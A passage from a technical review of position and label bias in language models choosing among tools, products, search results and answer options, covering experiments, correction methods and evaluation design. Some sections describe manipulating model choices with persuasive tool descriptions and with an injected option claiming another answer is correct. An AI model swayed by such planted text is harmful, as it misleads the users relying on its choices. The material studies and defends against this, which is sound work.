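In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two product cards and found that the models chose the first one too often. The models had to reply "Left" or "Right", and these words act as labels because each always refers to the same slot. A preference for the word "Left" would look like a preference for the first card, so this result does not belong with the evidence on unlabelled lists.

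In all these experiments, the model received everything it needed in one list. A real shopping agent may see only short listings and have to decide which ones to open before choosing a product. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) studied both steps in 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank deterred them less from inspecting a listing. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, which Wadi and Ma compare to the "lost in the middle" effect in long documents.

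When the agents then chose a product, position mattered mainly at low reasoning effort. In every model that put middle listings at a disadvantage, more effort reduced that disadvantage. The effect of reasoning may help explain the strong position effects in the JSON experiment, where Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models and the model gave its choice before its reason. Brief reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to prevent position bias, since the models in the marketplace experiment reasoned briefly before calling a service and still showed it.

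A web search agent can judge the pages it opens fairly and still miss the best one because it never opened it, just as it can miss results on a page of output it never requests. Measuring only the final choice would mix the effect of which pages the agent opens with the effect of how it chooses among them. There is also less direct evidence on choices among ordinary web results than on choices among tools and products, because the passages that Gruber's rerankers chose from were labelled with keys such as p0 and p1.

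### How the formats compare

The table shows why these experiments are not equally good evidence about unlabelled lists:

| Study | List | Identifiers | Answer | Order | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | two tools with identical descriptions | uninformative names, balanced between tools | tool call | both orders | first slot ahead by 72 points in two small models |
| Blankenstein and colleagues | five services with descriptions | real names | brief reasoning, then tool call | five rotations | distance from even slot shares of 0.17 to 0.50 |
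| Faghih and colleagues | two identical tools | names ending in 1 and 2 | one or more tool calls | number always goes with slot | GPT-4.1 used the first in 80.2% of cases, the second in 13.6% |
| Allouah and colleagues, JSON | eight products in an array | titles | slot number, then title | random | first slot has 7.5 times the odds of the last for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.9 times for GPT-4.1 |
| Allouah and colleagues, web shop | screenshot of eight products | titles | reasoning, then tool call | random | top row favoured by all three models |
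| Baig and colleagues | five hotels | invented names | hotel name | random | fifth slot 3.7 points below the first |
| Bito and colleagues | bulleted film or book titles | titles | ranked titles | shuffled, then reversed | 17% to 27% of pairs changed order |
| Buecheler and colleagues | two product cards | "Left" and "Right" | one of the two words | both orders | first card chosen too often, but label and slot coincide |

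The tool experiments by Wang and by Blankenstein and colleagues, along with the hotel and film experiments, give the best evidence for position bias without labels. In these experiments, an item's identifier did not depend on its position, and the model never had to answer with a number or word for a position. The JSON array of products looks most like a search tool's output, but it is weaker evidence because the model had to answer with a number.

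All of these experiments except the one with numbered tool names varied the order independently of the items, so an early position carried no information about quality. In a real shop or search engine, an early position might indicate quality, but it could also be a paid placement, and relying on it could then harm the buyer.

### Why clear differences between items shrink the effect

Wang's experiments show how much a position effect can depend on the items. GPT-5.4-nano had a gap of 72 points between the first and second slots when the two tools had identical descriptions, and 47 points when equivalent tools had descriptions with different neutral filler. The gap was zero when only one tool covered the place or language in the request. For example, when asked for a weather forecast for Nairobi, the model never chose a tool that covered only the United States, whichever tool was listed first.

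A simple model explains this pattern without any change in the strength of the position preference. Let $d$ be the advantage of the better tool and $b$ the bonus for the first slot, both measured in log-odds. The chance of choosing the better tool is then

$$P_{\text{first}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}, \qquad P_{\text{second}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}.$$

A bonus of 1.8 reproduces the 72-point gap for identical tools. Keeping the bonus fixed and increasing the advantage of the better tool gives:

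| Advantage $d$ | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 14% | 72 |
| 2 | 98% | 55% | 43 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 90% | 10 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 1 |

When the model is almost certain to choose the better tool, the bonus from position can barely change the probabilities. For the same reason, order matters most in lettered questions when the model is uncertain. A small position effect in a list with an obvious winner is therefore weak evidence that the model has no position preference.

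The product experiments fit this account. Allouah and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which only one of eight products fit the stated budget or had the requested colour or brand. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct product every time, although its position varied at random. Claude Sonnet 4 made mistakes only on the colour task, in 3.8% of trials.

A clear criterion can have a similar effect even when several products would be acceptable. When the prompt for the JSON array told the models to ignore position and added that the buyer was sensitive to price, the first slot's share for identical products fell to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 15% for GPT-4.1. The price difference that the first slot's advantage over the last was worth fell even more, from about 118% to about 20% for Claude and from about 58% to less than 1% for GPT-4.1. The models became much more responsive to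 price, so a small saving could outweigh the remaining slot effect.

Even a useless difference between items can override the effect of their order. Faghih and colleagues added a sentence to the description of one of two identical tools, calling it the most effective for its purpose and urging the model to use it whenever possible. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and at least one of the two correctly in 78.9%. It must therefore have chosen the edited tool in nearly all the cases it handled correctly, including those where that tool was listed second.

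Wang found the same with praise that contained no facts about what the tool could do. Without praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool 76% of the time when it was listed first and 29% when it was listed second. With four kinds of praise in the tool's description, the figures were 94% and 98%. In an exploratory test with five tools, three models always chose the one with sales language, wherever it was in the list. This removed the position effect but did not make the models better at choosing a tool on its merits.

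Real differences between options help only if the model recognises them. In some of Wang's trials, both tools could do the general job, but one had a numerical limit that was too low, such as three recipients for a newsletter with 120 subscribers. When the unsuitable tool also came with praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose the suitable one in 49% of trials overall. It did so about 85% of the time when the suitable tool came second, but only about 13% of the time when it came first.

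The preference thus reversed, from the first slot when the tools were identical to the second slot here. A fixed bonus for the first slot cannot explain this, so the simple model above is incomplete. Yin and colleagues similarly found that models favoured different positions depending on the quality of the options. Wang does not identify the cause, and the result comes from a small model and only four kinds of tool. It still shows that an objective difference between two items doesn't guarantee a small position effect.

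Presenting the difference more clearly did help in this case. Wang moved the limit from running text into a separate field, first with the praise in its own field and then with the praise removed. Nano's gap between the slots fell from 71 points to 48 and then to 20, always in favour of the second slot. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was smaller at first, at 14 points. It rose to 26 when the limit and the praise had separate fields and fell to zero when the praise was removed. Structured fields, such as those in JSON, can therefore make a model less dependent on order, but not reliably if one of them contains persuasive text.

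## Methods that correct or remove the bias

Some methods adjust a model's answers afterwards, while others change its prompts or how it processes the options. Several are order-invariant, meaning that reordering the options never changes the answer.

Liu and colleagues compared eight methods on one small decision model they built from Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows their results, in per cent, averaged over MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MASSIVE, three test sets that the training data did not cover. In MASSIVE, the model sorts requests to a digital assistant into 60 types. A run is one pass of a prompt through the model, and $K$ is the number of options.

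| Method | How it works | Runs per question | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | one order | 1 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 17.7 |
| PriDe | divides out an average preference for each slot | 1.2 to 4 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 |
| Slot temperatures | rescales each slot, using known answers | 1 | 59.6 | 47.1 | 17.7 |
| Shuffled training | new random order in each of two epochs | 1 | 58.7 | 46.9 | 16.7 |
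| Random orders | averages eight shuffles | 8 | 60.5 | 56.1 | 6.8 |
| Cyclic averaging | averages all rotations | $K$ | 60.5 | 55.5 | 7.0 |
| Runoff | shortlists, then averages rotations | 1 + shortlist | 60.3 | 60.3 | 0 |
| Separate encoding | processes options without the question | $K$ + 1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 0 |
| Tree attention | hides the options from one another | 1 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 0 |

Runoff and tree attention stop the flips and keep roughly the original accuracy. Combining many orders removes about 60% of the flips, and the first three methods hardly help. These results come from one small model that scores the options directly instead of answering with a letter, so they are mainly about position bias. A method that does badly here could still work against a strong preference for the letter A.

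### Dividing out a prior

PriDe, the correction method by Zheng and colleagues, divides a model's standing preference for each label, called the prior, out of its answers. The method assumes that the observed probability of label $k$ is the product of the prior and the model's real opinion of the option. For a question $q$ with its options in order $\pi$,

$$P_{\text{obs}}(k\mid q,\pi)=\frac{1}{Z_\pi}\,P_{\text{prior}}(k\mid q)\,P_{\text{true}}(o_{\pi(k)}\mid q).$$

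Here $o_{\pi(k)}$ is the option with label $k$, and $Z_\pi$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next step is to take logarithms and average them over the $K$ rotations. Every option has label $k$ in exactly one rotation, so the average of the last factor is the same for all labels and becomes part of a constant $C$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\pi}\log P_{\text{obs}}(k\mid q,\pi)=\log P_{\text{prior}}(k\mid q)+C.$$

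Exponentiating these averages and scaling them to add up to 1 gives the prior. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 when A is solar power and 0.6 when A is coal. It answers "A" both times. The geometric means of each label's probabilities across the two orders are 0.69 for A and 0.28 for B, which scale to a prior of 0.71 and 0.29. Dividing the original probabilities by this prior and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives solar power a probability of 0.62 in both orders.

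Asking every question in every rotation would be as expensive as cyclic averaging. PriDe therefore does so for only a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applies the sample's average prior to the rest. With four options, this takes 1.15 runs per question on average. The following example corrects a question outside the sample:

| Label | Observed | Prior | Observed ÷ prior | Scaled to add up to 1 |
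|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The answer changes from A to B, because the model's preference for A was large enough to explain A's lead.

The derivation requires that the prior not depend on the order of the options. Using one average prior also requires it to be similar across questions, and Zheng and colleagues found some support for this similarity. Their estimates were stable whether they sampled 2% or 20% of the questions, and a prior from one subject area worked reasonably well in others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, and the new answer was typically among the model's top two.

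In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, however, PriDe slightly increased the flip rate. This is compatible with the result from Zheng and colleagues, who measured recall spread. Recall spread reflects a model's average preferences, which a single correction for all questions can remove. Liu and colleagues suggest that their model's sensitivity instead varied from question to question. They had also spread the correct answers evenly over the slots in its training data, which probably left little average preference to remove.

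PriDe can make the bias worse when it estimates the model's preferences from a small sample. Liu and colleagues had only 200 MASSIVE questions, so PriDe estimated preferences for 60 slots from about ten of them. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy grew from 11.0 to 15.2 points.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, avoid the extra runs by estimating the prior from the model's average answers to earlier inputs. This assumes that the correct answers are spread fairly evenly. If 60% of customers really ask about lost cards, dividing by the average would penalise the right answer. Zhang (2026) found a similar problem in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* when scoring possible answers to questions about pictures. An answer's average score across questions correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with how often it was correct. Dividing by that average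 removed useful information, and all four models answered fewer questions correctly.

### Combining several orders

Cyclic averaging asks the question once per rotation, so that each option takes every slot and every label once, and then averages the probabilities by option. If the score of option $i$ in slot $j$ is $c_i+b_j$, with $c_i$ for the content and $b_j$ for the slot, the average over all rotations is

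$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(c_i+b_j)=c_i+\bar b.$$

The average slot effect $\bar b$ is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. This cancellation is exact only when averaging log-probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues do. Zheng and colleagues average the probabilities instead.

In practice, much of the order dependence remains after averaging. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models on two tasks with 20 options each. Without averaging, reversing the list changed 33% of the answers on each task. With averaging, it changed 14% on one and 18% on the other. Averaging also raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.9 points, respectively. On a task with only two options, it reduced the share of changed answers from 18% to zero.

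The difference arises because two options have only two orders, and cyclic averaging uses both. Three options have six orders, which form two groups of three rotations. Rotating "coal, solar, oil" gives "solar, oil, coal" and "oil, coal, solar", but never "coal, oil, solar". Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, explains that the $K!$ orders of $K$ options form $(K-1)!$ such groups, and that cyclic averaging covers only the group containing the starting order. Four options have six groups, and 20 options have about $1.2\times10^{17}$.

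Options influence one another, so slot effects don't simply add up and the choice of group matters. Suppose a model rates solar power more highly when it comes right after coal. If the list starts as "coal, solar, gas, oil", solar comes right after coal in three of the four rotations. If it starts as "coal, gas, solar, oil", solar never does. The averages over the two sets of rotations can therefore favour different options.

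Sorting the options, for example alphabetically, before rotating them produces the same $K$ prompts for every input order, so a model that answers identical prompts identically will always make the same choice. With sorting, reversing the list in the picture experiments changed at most 0.95% of the answers in any test, and all the changed answers were exact ties. The choice still depends on which group the sorting happens to select.

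*IJev* tries to reduce that dependence by covering more groups. It orders the options by yes/no scores, computes a cyclic average, reorders the options by the result and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. With a single cyclic average, Qwen3-1.7B's mean accuracy on five benchmarks was 54.4%. Averaging the rounds raised it to 56.2%, but almost all of the gain came from one benchmark. With 20 options, the method takes up to 400 runs on the full list plus 20 yes/no questions, which is hard to justify for accuracy alone. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy better, and this benefit was more consistent than the accuracy gain.

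Stopping early can reduce the number of runs needed for cyclic averaging. Zhang and colleagues start with rotations that are far apart and stop once the leading option is far enough ahead. For Qwen2.5-7B, this took an average of 10.6 runs instead of 18 on one task and 9.0 instead of 20 on another. They could be 95% confident that stopping early changed fewer than 1% of the answers. For Qwen3-8B, they could not confirm that limit on either task.

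Random orders are an alternative to rotations. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, eight random orders left a gap of 7.8 points between average and worst-case accuracy on MMLU-Pro, slightly less than the 8.7 points left by ten rotations. This is probably because shuffling also changes which options are next to each other. But a different set of shuffles can produce a different answer, and the gap can still be larger for longer lists. On MASSIVE, eight random orders left a gap of 0.1 points with 4 options and 2.8 with 60.

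When the model returns only an answer, without probabilities, the program can use a majority vote. It asks the question in several orders, identifies each answer by its content and takes the most frequent one. When the small decision model chose among 151 options, voting over eight random orders reduced the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.7 points for a single order to 3.7, almost as low as the 3.3 achieved by averaging probabilities. The program also needs a tie-breaking rule that doesn't depend on the original order.

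### Combining rankings

Voting doesn't work well when the model ranks a whole list, since two rankings of 20 passages will rarely be identical. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed permutation self-consistency, which shuffles the list several times, has the model rank each version and computes the ranking closest overall to the results.

One way to measure how close two rankings are is to count the pairs of items they order differently. Suppose three shuffles of passages P, Q and R produce the rankings PQR, QPR and PRQ. P is ahead of Q in two of them, P is ahead of R in all three, and Q is ahead of R in two. PQR agrees with the majority on every pair, so it is the central ranking.

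On five datasets for sorting and passage reranking, the method improved scores by up to 34–52% for Mistral, 7–18% for GPT-3.5 and 8–16% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These are the largest gains reported, and the models are now old, so current models may gain less. The method needs only the model's written rankings, but each additional shuffle requires another full ranking. It also can't correct a preference for an item itself, such as a well-known brand, because that preference affects the ranking of every shuffle.

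### Shortlisting before comparing

Runoff, which Huang and colleagues developed, first shows the model one option at a time and scores each from the yes/no probabilities. It then shortlists the top options that together hold at least 99% of the probability, keeping at least three. Runoff sorts these options by score, has the model compare them in every rotation of that order, and averages the results.

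Neither step uses the original order, so the result does not depend on it if the model answers identical requests identically. The method also requires less computation than cyclic averaging when the shortlist is short. With 20 options and a shortlist of four, the model processes 20 options in the first step and 4 × 4 = 16 in the second, compared with 20 × 20 = 400 for cyclic averaging.

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on five benchmarks. Shuffling the options once changed 18.6% of the answers on average with ordinary prompts, 9.3% with cyclic averaging and none with Runoff. Runoff's average accuracy was 1.0 points lower than that of cyclic averaging for Qwen and 1.6 points lower for Gemma. On a 20-option task with Qwen, Runoff took 77 milliseconds per question and cyclic averaging took 308. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower because its two steps must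 run one after the other.

Options that a model would hardly ever choose can still affect its choice among the leading ones, so discarding them matters more than their low scores would suggest. With 20 options, shuffling only Qwen's top three changed 14.0% of its answers, while shuffling only the other 17 changed 15.3%. Shortlisting alone is not enough, because a shuffle still changed 15.8% of the answers when the model compared the shortlisted options once, in their original order.

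Runoff's main weakness is that it can drop the correct option before the comparison. For Qwen, the shortlist contained the correct answer for about 90% of questions. The loss was largest on reasoning questions, such as those in MMLU-Pro, where Gemma scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with cyclic averaging. The shortlist can also get very long when the model is unsure. In Liu and colleagues' test with 151 options, Runoff needed 98 runs per question and a median of 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for a single run.

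Some commercial services return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, which can change the shortlist. Runoff therefore left flip rates of 0.9% for Jev 1.13 and 1.4% for Mercury Decide. GPT-6 Luna repeated its answers exactly, and its flip rate fell from 13.2% to zero.

Hierarchical partitioning shortens each comparison without scoring the options separately. It divides the list into small groups, has the model choose a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. *Overwhelmed by Choice* tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on finding the relevant passage among 160. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.0%. The method took 42 requests per question, which matches groups of five (32 groups in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1). Because the requests in a round can run at the same time, the average time rose only from 2.5 to 6.0 seconds.

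A correct option that loses in an early round cannot return, and such losses became more common as lists grew. Groups of 10 or 20 generally did better than smaller ones. The result can still depend on the original order, which determines which options compete with each other and where they appear in their group. The paper doesn't report a flip rate for this method.

The same paper tried having the model choose from several shuffled versions of the list and then choose among the winners. This took 5.8 requests on average and reached 76.5% accuracy. But when the researchers repeated it with five sets of shuffles, average accuracy with 160 passages was 54.4%, below the 57.5% for a single request. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much this method helps.

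### Hiding the options from one another

The order of the options cannot matter if the model scores each one in a separate request, as in Runoff's first step. Used alone, these scores gave an average accuracy of 63.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 69.0% for the full method. In the picture experiments, scoring options separately also did 1.4 to 4.2 points worse than cyclic averaging on most datasets.

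Tree attention isolates the options within a single run by changing the attention mask. The usual causal mask lets "Oil" use information from every option before it, and tree attention blocks those connections:

| Tokens being processed | Question | "Coal" | "Solar power" | "Oil" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | yes | no | no | no |
| "Coal" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Solar power" | yes | no | yes | no |
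| "Oil" | yes | no | no | yes |
| Final token, in Liu and colleagues' version | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Within an option, each token still uses only itself and the tokens before it. The structure resembles a tree, with the question as the trunk and the options as branches. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), similar masks let models check several possible continuations of a text at once.

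*Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the options' position numbers must also match, because position encoding would otherwise distinguish the options even with the mask. Every option starts at the same number, right after the question. Some newer models need a further change. *RetiJev* (2026) uses Qwen3.5 models, in which most layers carry information forward through a running memory that an attention mask does not block. *RetiJev* therefore gives each branch its own copy of the memory as it was at the end of the shared text.

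In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a model trained with tree attention matched the ordinary model's average accuracy of 67.9% over all seven datasets. Adding the mask to the ordinary model without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Training with tree attention took about 20% longer per step. Answering short questions took about as long as in an ordinary run, but answering questions about long texts took about 45% longer.

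Separate encoding did much worse, with an average of 60.5%. It processes each option without the question or the other options, and compares the results only at the end. On questions with a negation, such as "which is NOT...", it scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. Most of the loss seems to come from leaving out the question, since tree attention also processes the options separately from one another but includes the question.

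### Scoring each option independently

Teng and colleagues go further with Prism-1, which has no final token that processes all the options. The model is asked whether the candidate that follows is correct, and it answers yes or no at the end of each option. Prism-1 converts these yes/no probabilities into probabilities over the options in the same way as Runoff's first step. Adding an option lowers the others' probabilities by the same factor, so the new option can win but cannot change how the others rank.

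This also protects against manipulation that order invariance alone does not stop. Teng and colleagues added an option containing a note claiming that a particular wrong option was correct. The note redirected none of Prism-1's decisions, but it redirected between 3% and 55% of those made with other methods, including two order-invariant designs in which the model processes all the options before answering. Text hidden in the question itself could still mislead Prism-1, because every option's score depends on the question.

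Averaged over five benchmarks, Prism-1 scored 79.5% with Gemma 4 12B and 78.0% with Qwen3-8B. The same models trained to answer with letters scored 80.4% and 77.9% with the options in their original order. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly under every rotation of the options, the letter-trained models scored 4.7 and 8.1 points below Prism-1.

The loss from isolation was larger on JevBench, a benchmark that the training data did not cover, where Prism-1 was 3.6 and 4.1 points behind. Isolation also requires fine-tuning, without which the two models answered only 28.5% and 32.5% of the validation questions correctly. Some questions can't be answered one option at a time, such as which item is the odd one out or whether "none of the above" is right. Teng and colleagues tried several ways of letting the options influence each other again, but none raised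 accuracy by more than chance variation on their benchmarks, which range from sorting messages by topic to choosing tools and page elements.

### Training on shuffled orders

Training on shuffled orders, which should keep an option's slot from affecting a model's answer, did not fully remove the bias in Teng and colleagues' letter-and-slot experiment. About 6% of the answers still changed after three passes through the training data.

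One reason for this plateau is that the training rewards correct answers but doesn't reward giving the same answer when the options are reordered. A model can learn that no slot is better on average and still choose based on the order when it is unsure. The model also trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, since three epochs use three orders for each question.

Liu and colleagues found that overfitting can cancel part of the benefit of shuffling. Averaged over seven datasets, the flip rate was 12.7% after one epoch, 11.0% after four epochs with new orders, and 16.5% after four epochs with the same orders. On the three datasets outside the training data, average accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.1% after four epochs with new orders. Some methods target the problem more directly by penalizing different answers to different orders, but the comparison did not include them.

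### Sorting the options

Sorting the options alphabetically before every request takes almost no extra computation and makes the result independent of their original order. This reduces the measured flip rate to zero, but the model remains just as sensitive to position. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% of the trained Gemma model's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's changed, while accuracy stayed about the same.

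Alphabetical order has nothing to do with the question, so sorting replaces one arbitrary order with another that never changes. In a marketplace, this can be worse than a random order. If a model favours the first slot, a service called "AAA Weather" would benefit every time, whereas shuffling would share the advantage among all the services. Adding an option can also change the choice among the existing ones, because it moves everything after it down the list. In Teng and colleagues' tests, adding one irrelevant option switched 3.1% of Gemma's answers and 2.2% of Qwen's from one existing option to another.

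Sorting is still useful as a first step before cyclic averaging, or when a program needs to give the same answer to the same request. However, its flip rate should not count as evidence that the position bias is gone.

### Methods for an ordinary API

An agent developer often has only a service that accepts text and returns text, and a list of tools or search results without labels. The table shows which methods work in that setting:

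| Method | What it needs | Unlabelled list, text-only service |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe | probabilities for labels or slots | impractical |
| Cyclic averaging | probabilities for the options | only as a vote |
| Runoff | yes/no and option probabilities | not in the tested form |
| Tree attention, Prism-1 | control of the model, usually fine-tuning | no |
| Shuffled training | fine-tuning | only if the service offers it |
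| Majority vote | answers to several orders | yes |
| Permutation self-consistency | rankings of several orders | yes |
| Hierarchical partitioning | one answer per group | yes |
| Sorting | control of the list | yes |

The methods in the upper part of the table can sometimes work with less access to the model. Zheng and colleagues applied PriDe to gpt-3.5-turbo, whose probabilities were not available, by sampling 100 answers and counting them, but that would be expensive in normal use. Decision services return only the probabilities of the options, which are enough for cyclic averaging and Runoff. Replacing the option letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the answer is possible with any service, but it doesn't correct position bias.

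For a single choice from a short list, a majority vote over several random orders is the simplest method that works everywhere. The program has to match answers across orders by a title, URL or other identifier that doesn't depend on the item's position. An agent should collect all the votes before it acts, so that it doesn't book a hotel for each vote. Most of the evidence for voting comes from decision models and labelled questions, so its benefit for JSON search results is uncertain.

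## Designing an evaluation that detects and controls the bias

An evaluator may want to measure label or position bias, or only to keep it from distorting another result, such as a comparison of two search tools. Measuring the bias takes much more work than controlling for it. The design below measures it in a model that receives eight search results as a JSON array and chooses one to open. The design is a proposal that combines published methods, not an established protocol.

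### Five versions of the same list

Suppose the query is "How long do solar panels last?" and each of the eight results has a title, a URL and a short excerpt. The model receives the same results in five versions, called arms:

| Arm | List | Answer | Change from the previous arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain lines lettered A to H | letter | |
| 2 | plain lines lettered A to H | URL | answer format |
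| 3 | the same lines with dashes | URL | label |
| 4 | JSON array with the same fields | URL | JSON layout |
| 5 | JSON array with a random id per result | id | ids, and answering with them |

Comparing arms 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the answer format, comparing arms 2 and 3 isolates the effect of the label, and comparing arms 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the JSON layout. The model could answer with titles instead of URLs, but two results can share a title, and URLs are easier to match exactly. Arm 5 both displays ids and asks for an id instead of a URL. An extra version of arm 4 that displays the ids but still asks for the URL would separate these two effects. The ids must be new random strings in every request, because numbered ids would again correspond to positions.

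Suppose the model chooses the first result 24% of the time in arm 1, 18% in arm 2 and 17% in the other three. An unbiased model would choose it 12.5% of the time. Answering by letter then accounts for 6 points of the excess, the presence of letters for 1 point, and position for the remaining 4.5.

This breakdown assumes that the effects are additive. Letters might matter more when the model also has to answer with one. The evaluator can check this with the fourth combination that Nowak and colleagues tested, which has dashes in the list and a letter as the answer. In arm 1, each letter also stays with one slot. Rerunning that arm with the letters in random order lets the evaluator count the same choices once by letter and once by slot.

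Published experiments cover parts of this design. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of three or four images. When the images were labeled with arbitrary two-character codes instead of letters, much like the ids in arm 5, it still picked the first image 51.8% of the time, against 27.8% expected by chance. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the answer options of a Ukrainian law exam without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. It chose the last option 31.0% to 47.7% of the time, depending on the labels, so label bias and position bias can appear in one model.

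The JSON layout needs its own arm because layout alone can change choices. When Buecheler and colleagues gave the decision model Jev product descriptions as a structured object instead of text, the price premium that offset a strong sales claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. Although this result concerns a sales claim rather than position, it suggests that findings from plain text may not hold for JSON.

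Measuring accuracy under each test condition helps evaluators check their own software. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) tested four models on MMLU questions with and without labels, in fixed and random order. Claude 3 Haiku answered 67.6% correctly in the standard format, 67.1% without labels, 64.6% in random order and 23.8% with both changes. The other three models also fell to between 23% and 26% with both changes, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 84.9% in the standard format.

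A scoring error that matched answers to the wrong options after the shuffle seems a more likely cause of Jeong and colleagues' low scores than the one they give. They interpret the scores as the models' real knowledge once the bias is gone, but guessing would give 25%, and gpt-3.5-turbo kept nearly all its accuracy when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters. An evaluator who sees accuracy drop to chance in one condition should look for such an error first.

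### Assigning results to slots

A Latin square puts every result in every slot equally often. It is a grid in which each item appears once in each row and once in each column. For four results P, Q, R and S, it could look like this:

| Order | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | S | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P | S |
| 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| 4 | S | P | R | Q |

This square also puts each result directly after every other result exactly once, which simple rotations do not. For eight results, the first order can be 1, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous order, with 8 becoming 1. The evaluator assigns the numbers to the results at random for each query, so the search ranking doesn't affect the assignment. The square uses only eight of the 40,320 possible orders, so it understates the worst case, as Liu and colleagues note of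 their own squares.

Balancing the slots in which items appear helps keep position bias from distorting a comparison between them, but it does not make the model less biased. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas, and used a Latin square to balance the slots almost perfectly. The slots had little effect on the choices. *CCD-Bench* credits this to the Latin square, but balancing cannot change which slots a model favours. The models may have had little bias on this task, or their different preferences may have cancelled out when the study pooled their results.

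The evaluator also needs to repeat identical requests to measure how often answers change when the order stays the same. For 100 of the queries, the model could receive one order eight times, to match the eight orders behind the flip rate. All requests should go to the same service over the same period. When Ovcharov sent 8,128 items twice through Anthropic's service at temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated every answer and Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.6%. But 5.3% of Haiku's answers and 6.7% of Sonnet's differed from those in a run through Amazon's service three months earlier, although total accuracy hardly changed. If the evaluator ran each arm on a different service, they could mistake such differences for an effect of the layout.

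### Identical, close and clear choices

The test should include three kinds of lists, and the evaluator should report them separately because an average would depend on the mix.

In the first kind, all eight results are copies of one page with different random URLs. Their content gives no basis for choosing one over another, so if the model picks one slot well above 12.5% of the time, that indicates position bias. The URLs rotate through the slots along with the results, so a preference for a particular URL cannot be mistaken for position bias.

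A test with identical items can detect a position preference but can also exaggerate its importance. When Buecheler and colleagues offered two identical products at the same price, every model chose the first almost every time, so all the models looked about equally biased. They then raised the price of one product. For the models that responded strongly to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price. It was worth 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored price.

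The second kind is close choices, in which several results answer the query about equally well. The evaluator can find them without relying on a list order by having people or a model grade each result separately. Most of the lists should be of this kind, because they resemble real decisions in which order could matter. In the product experiment, the first option won 56.3% of all trials but about 65% of those in which the sellers' claims had little influence.

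In the third kind, only one result answers the query. These cases test whether the model can do the task in every arm and whether the bias ever makes it miss an obvious answer.

### Why easy questions hide the bias

A test made up only of clear choices could miss a strong position bias. Tamba (2026) studied this problem in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* with inspect_permute, a program released in July 2026. The program extends *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing AI models. It asks each question with the options in every possible order and tests whether the answers depend on position.

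Tamba tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, using 24,000 requests in total. The tests could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The upper limit is a ceiling effect. A model with 99% accuracy across all rotations of the options can change its answer on at most 4% of four-option questions. Tamba writes that frontier models score above the detectable range on standard MMLU, so finding no bias there does not show that they are unbiased.

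The exact limits probably depend on the test. If Tamba divided the requests evenly, each model answered only 50 questions per subject, and a larger sample could detect smaller effects at higher accuracies. The lower limit also doesn't apply to every test. On Ovcharov's exam without questions, Sonnet 4.6 averaged only about 36% accuracy, but the bias was still obvious, with 12.2% accuracy when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last.

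Choices among similar search results have no correct answer, but a test can still miss position bias if the model strongly prefers one result. A small pilot can check for this. If the model picks the same page in all eight orders for nearly every query, the evaluator needs more closely matched results before concluding anything about bias.

### Prompts without content

Another way to look for a preference is to ask the model to choose among meaningless options. Jeong and colleagues sent each model 1,000 of these "null prompts", with options made of random letters. The share of choices that each slot receives estimates the model's standing preference for that slot.

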